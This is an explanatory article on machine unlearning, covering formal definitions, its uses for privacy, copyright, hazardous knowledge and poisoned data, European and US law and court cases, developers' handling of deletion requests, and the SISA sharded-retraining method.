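# Machine unlearning: removing private or unwanted data from trained AI models, and why it lags behind capabilities

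## What machine unlearning is and why it is wanted

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain data, without retraining it from scratch. The unwanted data might be one patient's medical record, a newspaper's archive, texts about dangerous pathogens, or examples that an attacker secretly added to the training files. Researchers first worked on small statistical classifiers, but since about 2023 much of the field has moved to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

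Removing data from a trained model is harder than ordinary deletion because of how the data enters the model. The difficulty is easy to underrate because computers normally delete things very well.

### How data enters a model

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the formula fit a set of examples. Engineers guide the search with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on those examples. They compute its gradient, which shows how quickly the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. They then shift every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat both steps, often many thousands of times.

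Suppose a model with a single parameter has to guess the salary of somebody in an office of four, where the salaries are 30, 32, 34 and 104 thousand, and the loss is the average squared error. If the parameter starts at 40, gradient descent raises it step by step to 50, the average, where the loss is lowest. Now the best-paid employee asks for her record to be deleted, and somebody erases the 104 from the file. The model still guesses 50, so anyone who knows the other three salaries can work out hers. A model trained only on the three remaining records would guess 32.

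*Descent-to-Delete* (2020) points out that erasing a user's record from a database may keep it out of future models but does nothing about the models that already exist. Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), describe a colleague who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched Google for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and news about the show kept appearing on the colleague's phone even after he had deleted the search from his history.

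In the office, the repair is simple arithmetic: (4 × 50 − 104) / 3 = 32. A neural network, the kind of model behind modern AI, can't be repaired this way. It has millions or billions of parameters, and each training example changes many of them slightly, by amounts that depend on the changes made by all the earlier examples. Tracing one example's influence through training, accurately and with a reasonable amount of computation, is an open problem, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024).

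Language models learn by predicting text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the loss is high when it gave the true continuation a low probability. Developers first train the model on a vast, general collection of text, then usually continue on a smaller, chosen set, such as examples of helpful answers. This further training, called fine-tuning, uses the same loss, gradients and small steps. Many unlearning methods are fine-tuning with a loss chosen to push the model away from the unwanted material.

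A trained language model can reproduce some passages from its training data almost word for word, which is called memorisation. It can also apply patterns to inputs that weren't in its training data, such as adding two numbers that never appear together there, which is called generalisation. Most of what a useful model learns is generalisation, according to Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, and researchers are still working out how the two relate. The difference matters a great deal for unlearning because a memorised phone number may come from a single web page, whereas a general pattern has no single source to remove. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman, which might still draw something that looks like him.

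### What counts as having unlearned

Researchers judge unlearning by comparing the resulting model with a retrained reference model. The forget set F is the part of the full training set D whose influence should be removed, and the retain set, written D\F, is everything else. The reference model is trained from scratch on D\F alone, so nothing in it can come from F.

An unlearning procedure takes the original model and the forget set and returns a new model, Unlearn(model, F). Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, gave an early formal definition for the deletion of a single record, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it for a whole forget set. Unlearning is exact when

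distribution of Unlearn(model, F) = distribution of Train(D\F)

for every dataset D and every forget set F within it. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Random seeds fix such things as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and a different seed gives slightly different parameters. Two retraining runs on identical data would already disagree with each other, so it makes no sense to ask an unlearned model to match one of them number for number. What has to match is the whole spread of models that each process could produce, with the same probabilities.

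Under this definition, an unlearned model may still do well on F. In 2023, Triantafillou and colleagues ran a public competition based on a scenario in which a model is trained to guess people's ages from photographs, and some of those people then ask for their data to be deleted. A model that was never trained on a particular face will often still guess that person's age about right, because it was trained on many other faces. An unlearned model that failed on exactly the deleted faces would match the reference poorly, and its failures might reveal who had asked to be deleted.

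Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, so most work settles for a relaxed version. Write U for the model that the unlearning procedure returns and R for a retrained one, both of them random. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(R ∈ S) + δ

and

Pr(R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(U ∈ S) + δ.

The first number, ε (epsilon), limits how far the odds may differ. When δ is zero, no kind of outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely under one process as under the other. That limit is about 1.1 times when ε is 0.1, 2.7 times when it is 1, and 148 times when it is 5. Triantafillou and colleagues connect this limit to the error rates of a tester who must say whether a model came from unlearning or from retraining. If the tester makes both kinds of mistake equally often, their inequality implies an error rate of at least 47.5% at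 ε = 0.1, barely better than tossing a coin, however much computing power the tester has. The minimum error rate falls to 27% at ε = 1 and 0.7% at ε = 5. Since the guarantee at ε = 5 allows a tester to be nearly always right, a claim of (ε, δ)-unlearning means little without the values of ε and δ.

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the second number, δ (delta), as a cap on the probability that the ε bound fails. A procedure that retrains properly 99 times in 100, and otherwise returns the original model, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. Protecting the person whose data is deleted calls for a far smaller δ than that. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning.

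Requiring only that the new parameters be close to those of a retrained model is too weak a test, though a simpler one. Guo and colleagues show this using a linear model with one weight for each training record. The weight is zero if the record was never in the data and non-zero if it was. Shrinking that weight to almost zero brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anybody who inspects it can still tell that the record was there.

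The two inequalities come from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what an output can reveal about any one person in a dataset. Training with strong differential privacy makes it unnecessary to unlearn a single record later, because no single record has much influence on the model. Guo and colleagues note that it also usually reduces accuracy significantly. A model can be easy to unlearn from without being differentially private. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its examples and compares new cases with them, is not differentially private but can drop a record instantly.

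The standard definition is also arguably too strict. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) considers an algorithm that responds to a deletion request by retraining from scratch on a smaller set of data, with the deleted records removed. The algorithm fails even though this training uses no deleted records, because the definition compares its result with that of training on all the remaining data. Some users of unlearning may not need a guarantee against the most knowledgeable attacker imaginable.

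### The four main uses

Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, describes two motives for unlearning. The first is access revocation, where people want to withdraw data that a model has already been trained on, such as personal data or copyrighted works. The second is model correction, where a developer wants to remove something undesirable that the model learned, such as hazardous knowledge or the effects of bad data. Liu thinks weaker proof of removal can be enough for model correction. People routinely deploy models they consider safe enough, whereas someone exercising a legal right may be owed proof that the data is gone.

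An email about personal data prompted the work of Ginart and colleagues. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers who may withdraw at any time, wrote to tell researchers that some participants no longer wanted their data used. By then, scientists had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. Deleting the withdrawn rows from a spreadsheet takes a minute, but each classifier would still reflect the deleted data, like the office model that still guesses 50.

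*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged unauthorised use of their copyrighted content. If the *New York Times*, one of those newspapers, asked for its articles to be removed, it could hand over the articles, but Liu observes that it could not list every quotation and reworking of them elsewhere on the web, and a model can learn from those too. A forget set containing only the originals would leave much of the same content in the retain set. Liu also doubts that unlearning is the natural remedy here, since AI companies seem to prefer to stop their models from reciting training text, and payment is another way to settle the dispute.

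When the target is hazardous knowledge, the goal is to remove an ability, which the model could have learned from many textbooks and papers, rather than a particular document that someone has asked to have removed. The WMDP benchmark, from 2024, consists of more than 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A developer tests a model on the questions before and after unlearning, hoping for a much lower score with ordinary abilities intact. The benchmark doesn't include a retrained model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues would not call this "unlearning" at all, and that dispute affects how to decide what to remove.

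The clearest case for unlearning is data that is mistaken or poisoned, meaning planted by an attacker to corrupt a model. Cao and Yang studied an independent re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript programs, and designed an attack that weakened it by planting misleading samples in its training data. Once the operator finds such samples, the operator knows the exact forget set and needs to act quickly, since the detector stays unreliable until their effect is gone. On a real dataset from Huawei, retraining took more than a day, while Cao and Yang's unlearning method took just under a second.

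### From support vector machines to language models

The technique is older than the privacy motive. In 2000, Cauwenberghs and Poggio's *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* described an exact way to train a support vector machine one example at a time. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary, leaving as wide a margin around it as it can. Only the examples on the edge of the margin, or on the wrong side of that edge, determine where the boundary runs. The method could also remove examples. Removing one that didn't affect the boundary changed nothing, and for the others the method computed step by step how the boundary should move. Cauwenberghs and Poggio called this decremental "unlearning". They used it to estimate how well the classifier would generalise, by removing each example in turn and checking whether the classifier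 still got it right.

The other motive came from European privacy law. In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten" in search results, and by that October Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. Cao and Yang cited those removals in the 2015 paper that named machine unlearning. Their method generalises the arithmetic of the office average. Many simple learning algorithms depend on the data only through a few sums, such as the number of malicious programs that contain a given feature. If the operator stores these sums, it can remove an example by subtracting its contribution and recomputing the model. Cao and Yang tested unlearning on four real systems. In three, the unlearned version agreed with a retrained version on every prediction they checked. In the fourth, a spam filter that relied on existing unlearning techniques, the two versions agreed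 on 99.4% of predictions.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018 with a right to erasure, although lawyers still debate whether that right covers trained models. Formal definitions of unlearning followed soon after. Ginart and colleagues paired theirs with two methods for deleting data from k-means clustering, a standard way of sorting data into groups. On average, these methods ran more than 100 times faster than starting over. Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for linear classifiers. The mathematics in both cases relied on the models being simple, which deep neural networks are not. Triantafillou and colleagues scored the entries to their 2023 competition, which drew more than 1,100 teams, by experiment rather than by proof.

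Language models then changed what people asked of unlearning. An early attempt in 2023 aimed to make a model forget Harry Potter. According to Liu, GPT-4 wrote plausible alternative continuations of the text, in which Potter might study baking instead of magic, and the model was trained on those. Other researchers found that the model could still answer Harry Potter trivia. WMDP drew attention to hazardous knowledge in 2024. By 2026 Xu and colleagues were extending the subject to AI agents, which keep memories, search indexes and cached files outside the model. Information can come back from one of those stores after the model itself has lost it.

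## Deciding what has to be removed

Before a developer can make a model forget something, someone has to decide what to remove. People who ask for unlearning may want at least three different things. They may want the developer to remove the influence of specific records, such as 400 patient files that a hospital uploaded by mistake. They may want the developer to remove the model's knowledge of a person, a work or a subject, whatever its source. Or they may only want the model to stop producing certain outputs. A developer can do any one of these properly without doing the other two.

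A developer knows exactly what to remove only when the request is a list of records. Yoon and colleagues show how quickly other requests become vague. A request to forget Stephen King might cover the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them, or other people's discussion of the films. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it isn't clear whether the model may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. A ban on help with bomb-making might cover only step-by-step instructions or also a lot of ordinary chemistry. The training data doesn't settle these questions, so somebody has to choose a policy, and two sensible companies could choose differently.

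### What the word "unlearning" should cover

Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for removing listed records, judged against a retrained model. They call it suppression when training makes particular answers less likely, obfuscation when it scrambles a model's internal activity so that its answers on a topic become unreliable, and editing when it overwrites one fact with another. They count training a model to reply that it doesn't know as a form of alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. A filter placed around the model removes nothing from it. They think all of these methods can be valuable, but object that readers who see the word "unlearning" can't tell which one a developer is promising.

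In one of their examples, a company improves its model's maths skills by training it, without permission, on worked solutions that another company's model wrote. The company then has to make its model unlearn the solutions. It could train the model to refuse every question in that collection. A test made of those questions would show complete forgetting, although the model would still have the skill it gained. Under the stricter definition, the model should end up only as good at maths as it would have been without the solutions.

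One argument for defining unlearning more broadly is that many people care mainly about what the model outputs. Someone worried about bomb instructions wants the model not to give them, and doesn't much care what a model trained without them would have done. The stricter standard, which is to match a model trained without the data, is also hard to check because retraining a leading model is usually far too expensive. Even the retrained model may not do what anyone wants, since it may make up facts about a person because it no longer has the true ones, or repeat the deleted facts because they also appeared in other sources.

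Yoon and colleagues largely accept these points but reply that an expensive goal is still a distinct goal. Researchers who can't retrain a large model can compare it with a stand-in, such as the last version saved before the disputed data was added, as long as they say so. Someone who wants the model not to output facts it learned from legitimate sources is asking for a policy on outputs, not deletion.

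Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) use "unlearning" broadly in their survey, *SoK*. They define the goal as matching the outputs of a retrained model, but the methods they list include adding examples or instructions to the prompt, which leaves every parameter unchanged. They separate methods meant to remove knowledge from those meant to suppress it because, they suggest, data protection law may demand removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may need only suppression.

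A method's intended purpose is a weak guide to what it does, though. Gradient ascent, which roughly runs training in reverse on the forget set, is the main removal method in Ren and colleagues' scheme. Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression, because it lowers the probability of certain outputs without any general assurance that the result resembles a retrained model. Ren and colleagues also cite growing evidence that many methods meant for removal may work as suppression. A regulator therefore couldn't tell whether anything had been removed just from knowing that a developer had used a "removal-intended" method.

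Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as the general word as long as a qualifier is added, as in "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning", and the qualifier also determines what counts as evidence. That is probably the best compromise anyone can hope for, because many researchers already use the word broadly.

### Why a concept is not a set of records

A general pattern is difficult to remove from a model because it has no single source to delete. Bogen and colleagues use the term "latent information" for what a model can infer from such patterns, and "observed information" for the data it processed in training.

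The Spiderman example has a real counterpart in CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but CommonCanvas can still draw a close likeness of him because the licensed pictures included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World.

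A developer might respond by also removing the holiday photographs, then other cartoon mice, then perhaps cartoon rodents in general. By then the model would have lost a lot that nobody objected to, and the list would still have no natural end. A particular file is either in the training set or not, but two engineers asked to list everything that conveys "Mickey Mouse" would produce different lists. They would then train different reference models, and could disagree about whether a third model had unlearned him.

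Hazardous knowledge raises the same problem. Some material, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, is risky enough that a developer might leave it out. But much of the danger lies in what can be derived from ordinary material. Bogen and colleagues note that a school chemistry course contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and removing all school chemistry would be a great loss.

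Suppression, by contrast, can apply to latent information to some degree, but the information may stay in the parameters and surface when somebody phrases a question in an unusual way. Even a model that never gives a dangerous answer can contribute to a dangerous project, because a user who already has a harmful recipe might need only an ordinary explanation of one step. Whether that explanation does harm depends on what the user knows and intends, which no change to the model can control.

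Both approaches can also unintentionally damage other knowledge. Removing one set of facts from the training data may change a model's answers about apparently unrelated facts, and it is hard to predict which ones.

### One woman asks for deletion

Suppose Susan, who lives in Philadelphia, asks a company to delete her data from its language model. The company trained the model on its customers' messages and a large collection of web pages. The model may hold information about her from three kinds of source, and retraining would affect each differently.

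The first is her own records, which are the messages she sent from her account, including one that contains her phone number. The company can find these by looking up the account. If it retrains the model without them, they cannot influence the new parameters. The new model could still produce her number by accident, since it has seen many other phone numbers. If it has learned that Philadelphia numbers often begin with 215, a blind guess at the remaining seven digits would be right about once in ten million attempts.

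Susan also appears on pages written by other people. A local newspaper listed her time in a race, and her friend Carlos wrote a blog post about going to her birthday party. If the forget set contains only her account records, the retrained model will still be influenced by these pages. If Carlos also put her phone number in his post, the model may still be able to reproduce it. The company could add such pages to the forget set, but it would have to find them all and distinguish her from other people named Susan. It would also have to decide how much of each page to remove, and Carlos may want his post left alone. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures in which the person is only in the background.

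Finally, some facts appear in none of the training texts, including those a model can reach by simple deduction. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, one text places Carlos at Susan's house on Thursday for the party, and another gives her home as Philadelphia. A model could infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, which would be wrong if he joins by video call. Retraining prevents that deduction only if it leaves out one of the two texts and no other source supplies the missing fact.

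Other inferences rest on statistics about other people. Suppose Susan once told the company's chatbot that she has diabetes, and the original model gives this a probability of 99%. The company retrains without her messages. A user then describes her age, weight and family history to the new model, which answers 30% because it has learned from other people's data that 30% of people like her have diabetes. The deletion has worked perfectly, but the model can still make a fairly revealing guess about her health. Forcing the answer down to zero would make the model less like the retrained reference model and its medical estimates less accurate.

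The phone number and the diagnosis were in the same deleted messages, but retraining hides the number much better than the diagnosis. Nothing else in the data predicts an arbitrary fact like a phone number, while a diagnosis can be predicted from the data that remains. Whether retraining is enough depends on Susan's objection. If she objects to the company using her messages without her consent, retraining resolves her complaint. If she wants to stop strangers from asking the model about her health, she needs some control over its outputs, and retraining may not help.

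### European data protection law

Susan's legal rights depend on where she lives. If she lived in Dublin, Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, would give her the right to have an organisation erase her personal data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applied. For example, the organisation might no longer need the data, she might have withdrawn the consent that its use depended on, or the organisation might have used the data unlawfully.

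The right doesn't apply where the organisation needs the data for freedom of expression and information, to meet a legal obligation, for public health, or to bring or defend legal claims. Nor does it apply to data used for research if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The newspaper that printed Susan's race time could probably rely on the exception for freedom of expression. It is less clear whether the company that trained a model on the newspaper's page could too.

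Article 17 covers personal data and doesn't mention models or parameters, so whether it applies to a trained model depends largely on whether the model contains personal data. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, whether trained models do. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board answered that it depends on the model. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters as mathematical objects, even if the developer never intended the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if personal data about the people in its training set is very unlikely to be extracted or to come out in response to ordinary queries. In judging this, regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

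That test affects the choice between removal and suppression. The EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running a model if the developer can show that the model is anonymous. A filter on a chatbot may stop ordinary queries from revealing Susan's number, but someone who has the parameters may still be able to extract it. Anyone can switch off the filter on an open-weight model, so that kind of suppression would seem to do very little to show that the model is anonymous.

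The EDPB mentions unlearning in a list of extra safeguards that a developer may offer when it argues that its interest in using personal data outweighs the interests of the people concerned. It suggests that a developer could let people report cases in which a model recites their data, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and assess unlearning techniques. The list also includes methods applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". The EDPB warns against confusing such safeguards with what the law already requires, so its opinion encourages unlearning but does not accept it as a way to satisfy Article 17.

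If a developer broke the law when it built the model, a regulator can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The measure has to be proportionate, and regulators may take into account the number of people affected, the cost, and whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

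European law has a precedent for accepting suppression. Bogen and colleagues point to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to remove certain links from the results shown to people in Europe, but not necessarily to delete the information from its underlying storage. However, a search index is easier to control than a language model because the operator can look up an entry and hide it.

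The European Commission drew the same distinction in November 2025, when it proposed amendments to the GDPR. Under its draft, a developer that found sensitive data, such as health data, in a model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs. Putting removal before suppression is sensible, but much depends on how "disproportionate" is interpreted.

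### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California law is more explicit about models. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's Consumer Privacy Act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. Developers there can no longer argue that model parameters, by their nature, cannot contain personal information.

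California's right to deletion is narrower than this suggests. It covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the Act excludes much publicly available information. Susan could ask the company to delete her messages, but her request probably wouldn't cover the newspaper's report of her race time. Bogen and colleagues report that California's regulators treat inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone.

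A business normally has 45 days to respond, and can extend that once by another 45. That is reasonable for deleting rows from a database, but a large model may take months to train, so a developer can't retrain it for each request. The Act doesn't specify an alternative.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has used the blunter remedy of making companies delete whole models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, which it said had misled users about its use of face recognition and kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photographs and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its app Kurbo had collected from young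 children without their parents' permission. A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in its shops, contained a similar requirement.

Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. Deleting the whole model avoids the technical problem of removing data from it, and deprives the company of whatever it gained by breaking the rules. But these were fairly specialised systems, and the FTC said their owners had misused data on a large scale. Destroying a general-purpose model because one person asked for deletion would be grossly disproportionate, and Bogen and colleagues regard requiring this as an extreme reading even of European law. Unlearning appeals to regulators partly because it could give them a remedy between fining a company and destroying its model.

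### Whether a model contains copies of works

In copyright law, the equivalent question is whether a model's parameters, often called weights, contain copies of the works in its training data. If they do, a rights holder may have grounds to demand changes to the model itself. Otherwise, the dispute is mostly about how the developer obtained the works and what the model outputs.

Two courts reached different conclusions, within a week of each other in November 2025, on whether a trained model contains copies of works it was trained on. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, in the High Court in London, concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which took place outside the United Kingdom, but argued that the model was itself an infringing copy. The judge disagreed because the model didn't store the photographs. *GEMA v OpenAI*, in the Munich Regional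 Court, was brought by a body that collects royalties for composers and songwriters. It concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that memorisation in the parameters was a form of copying.

The same Munich court considered these issues again on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a report for a journalists' union, lists four infringements involving six songs: copying them for training in the United States, memorising them in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and reproducing the songs in its outputs. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some of the original sound but still counts as a copy. According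 to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*, Suno may no longer generate close imitations of the six songs without permission. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages.

The Freelance sees a direct contradiction between the Munich court and the High Court. They may well conflict on the law, but the evidence also differed. The Munich cases concerned a few well-known songs that people could extract from the models. Getty's argument concerned a whole model, trained on an enormous number of images, most of which it couldn't hold in full. A model can memorise some works and not others, so a court might reasonably find a copy of one song in a model that contains no copy of most of its training data. These questions remain unsettled because the Munich rulings come from a court of first instance, and in December 2025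 Getty obtained permission to take its argument to the Court of Appeal.

The difference affects whether a developer needs unlearning. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a developer that only filters its model's outputs still has an unauthorised copy in the parameters, and would have to remove the song or pay for a licence. Under the High Court's reasoning, the parameters contain no copy to remove, so a good filter might be enough.

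American courts ask, among other things, whether an output is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and whether the use was fair. Neither test can be turned into a rule that a filter could apply. Bogen and colleagues also warn against using retraining as evidence in these cases. A company accused of copying an artist's picture might train a second model without the picture, show that it draws much the same thing, and argue that the picture made no difference. But the remaining training data may contain other copies of the picture or works based on it. If the second model draws something different, the artist can't safely conclude that the picture was the cause, because two models trained on exactly the same data may produce quite different images.

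### What developers do with requests

When a request arrives, developers can block outputs, leave the data out of future training, or change the existing model's parameters. Companies' public statements mostly concern the first two options.

Blocking a name in the model's output is the quickest method. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would break off with an error message when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because the chatbot falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Another was David Mayer, a name that OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Such a filter doesn't distinguish between people who share a name, so a request from one Brian Hood also blocks responses that name the others.

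Blocking can also be too crude to correct a single fact. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it had no way to block the wrong date without blocking everything else about the person. Filtering also requires specifying what to block. To keep Susan's phone number out of the model's answers, the company may have to store the number permanently, even though she asked for it to be deleted.

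Leaving data out of future training is easier to promise than removing it from a trained model. When Anthropic began in August 2025 to train on the chats of consumers who hadn't opted out, it said they could opt out later and keep new chats out of future training, but their earlier chats would remain in models it had already trained or started to train. Meta gave Europeans a form for objecting before it trained on their public posts in 2025, but warned that it might still use information about them in other people's posts. This is the same problem as Carlos's blog, on a very large scale.

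Neither company promised to alter a finished model for one person. Chris Castle, a music lawyer and campaigner, thinks artists often miss this. In *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), he warns them not to treat a promise to leave their work out of future training as proof that an existing model has unlearned it. He has an interest in persuading musicians to insist on payment in advance, but the distinction is correct.

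There are technical reasons for the companies' caution. Exact methods that need less computation than full retraining usually depend on how the developer originally trained the model, and Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can add the necessary structure to a finished model such as Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Most methods that adjust finished language models don't guarantee that the data is gone. A company that told Susan it had removed her messages from its model's parameters might not be able to prove it.

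Handling more objections before training starts would help. The EDPB suggests that developers wait a reasonable time between collecting data and using it, and give people an unconditional right to opt out during that period. Developers could batch later requests so that one retraining run deals with thousands of them. Susan's messages would then keep influencing the current model until its replacement was ready. Her wait depends largely on how much of the model the company has to retrain.

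## Retraining without the data, in whole or in part

The surest way for a company to remove Susan's messages from a model is to delete them from the training set and train a new model from scratch. This is exact unlearning by definition. Methods that need less computation retrain only part of the model or estimate what retraining would have changed.

### What full retraining guarantees and costs

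The guarantee depends on how the company made the new model, which nobody can confirm by inspecting its parameters. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that training on different data can produce the same parameters. Susan therefore has to trust that the company left her messages out, unless a regulator audits its code. The company also has to withdraw the old model, since every copy still reflects her data.

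The main obstacle to retraining a large language model is cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost about $490 million. It calculated this figure in two ways, from the rental price of the chips and from their depreciation plus the price of electricity. Training used about 310 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 30,000 American homes use in a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the emissions at 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent.

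Newer models may well cost more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a similar run would cost about $1.7 billion one year after Grok 4. But published estimates for individual models haven't reached that level. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, and the most expensive run is in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

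Retraining costs less than developing the model did, because the company needn't repeat its experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research computing costs at all three AI companies it examined. A rich company could afford to retrain occasionally. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a run as expensive as Grok 4's would take about 5% of that quarter's spending. But retraining separately for each of a hundred deletion requests would cost $49 billion.

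Retraining takes much less computation if the unwanted data was used only late in training. A company that used Susan's messages only for fine-tuning can go back to the version of the model it saved before fine-tuning and repeat that stage without her messages.

### Splitting the data so that less needs retraining

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a training method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) that makes such shortcuts available for any record.

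Suppose a shop has 200,000 customer records and wants to predict who will buy a product. It splits the records at random into 20 shards of 10,000 and trains a separate model on each. The models never exchange gradients or parameters, so each record can influence only one model. To make a prediction, the shop runs all 20 models and takes the majority vote.

The shop also divides each shard into, say, ten slices of 1,000 records. It trains that shard's model on the first slice and saves the parameters as a checkpoint, then continues training on the first two slices together and saves another checkpoint, and so on until it has used all ten.

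When a customer in slice 7 of shard 12 asks for deletion, the shop erases her record, loads the checkpoint from just before slice 7, and repeats the training from there. It leaves the other 19 models alone. This is exact unlearning because none of the models or checkpoints the shop keeps was trained on her record. "Exact" here means equivalent to training a new set of 20 models on the remaining records, and such a set may be less accurate than one model trained on all of those records.

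Slicing cuts the average time to retrain a shard by at most a third, however many slices there are. With ten slices, the average saving is 30%. Retraining is 5.5 times faster if the deleted record was in the last slice, but a record in the first slice means retraining the whole shard. The saving is limited because the later stages use the most data and take the most time, and almost every deletion means repeating them.

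The saving from sharding depends on how many requests the shop handles together. If deletions fall at random among S shards, the chance that one deletion misses a particular shard is 1 − 1/S, and the chance that k deletions all miss it is (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^k).

With 20 shards, ten deletions affect about 8 of them and a hundred affect nearly all 20. Using more shards helps, up to a point:

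| Deletions in one batch | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Shards to retrain, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| 10 | 8.0 (40%) | 9.6 (10%) |
| 60 | 19.1 (95%) | 45.3 (45%) |
| 100 | 19.9 (99%) | 63.4 (63%) |
| 300 | 20.0 (100%) | 95.1 (95%) |

With 20 shards, handling a hundred requests one at a time would mean retraining a shard a hundred times, which is as much work as training the whole system five times. Batching the requests cuts this to about one full training.

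Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time at around three requests per shard, or 60 requests for 20 shards. They thought this was enough, since Google's right-to-be-forgotten requests suggested that people ask to delete only about one record in a million. That argument is weaker for very large datasets, because the number of affected shards depends on the number of requests, not their share of the data. At that rate, a dataset of a billion records would lead to about 1,000 requests, enough to affect all 20 shards in a single batch.

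A company can reduce retraining if it knows who is likely to request deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a business with customers in three countries, one of which produced far more requests per person than the others. Grouping the likely requesters together meant retraining on fewer records, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that this could be unfair. People whom a model treats badly may be especially likely to withdraw their data, and concentrating their records in a few shards could make the model's predictions about them worse.

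The guarantee also assumes that people request deletions without reacting to the model. But someone may request deletion because of what the model predicts about her, and those predictions depend partly on how the company split the data. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) modifies the method to cover such requests by choosing each shard independently of the others. A record can then be in several shards, and deleting it requires retraining the model for each of those shards.

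### What sharding does to accuracy, and why language models seldom use it

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

SISA did much worse on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For 39 deletions, it was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and the model's top five guesses included the right label 19.45 percentage points less often. This is probably because ImageNet has only about 1,300 photographs per category, so each of the 20 models had about 64 examples of each category, while each model trained on the house numbers had about 3,000 examples of each digit.

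Averaging the models' confidence in each label, instead of counting votes, recovered some of the loss. Starting from a model already trained on public images helped much more. When Bourtoule and colleagues did this and used SISA only for further training on a smaller collection, splitting that collection into ten shards lowered top-five accuracy by less than one percentage point. But SISA then covers only the data from the further training, so the company can't use it to remove what the model learned from the public images.

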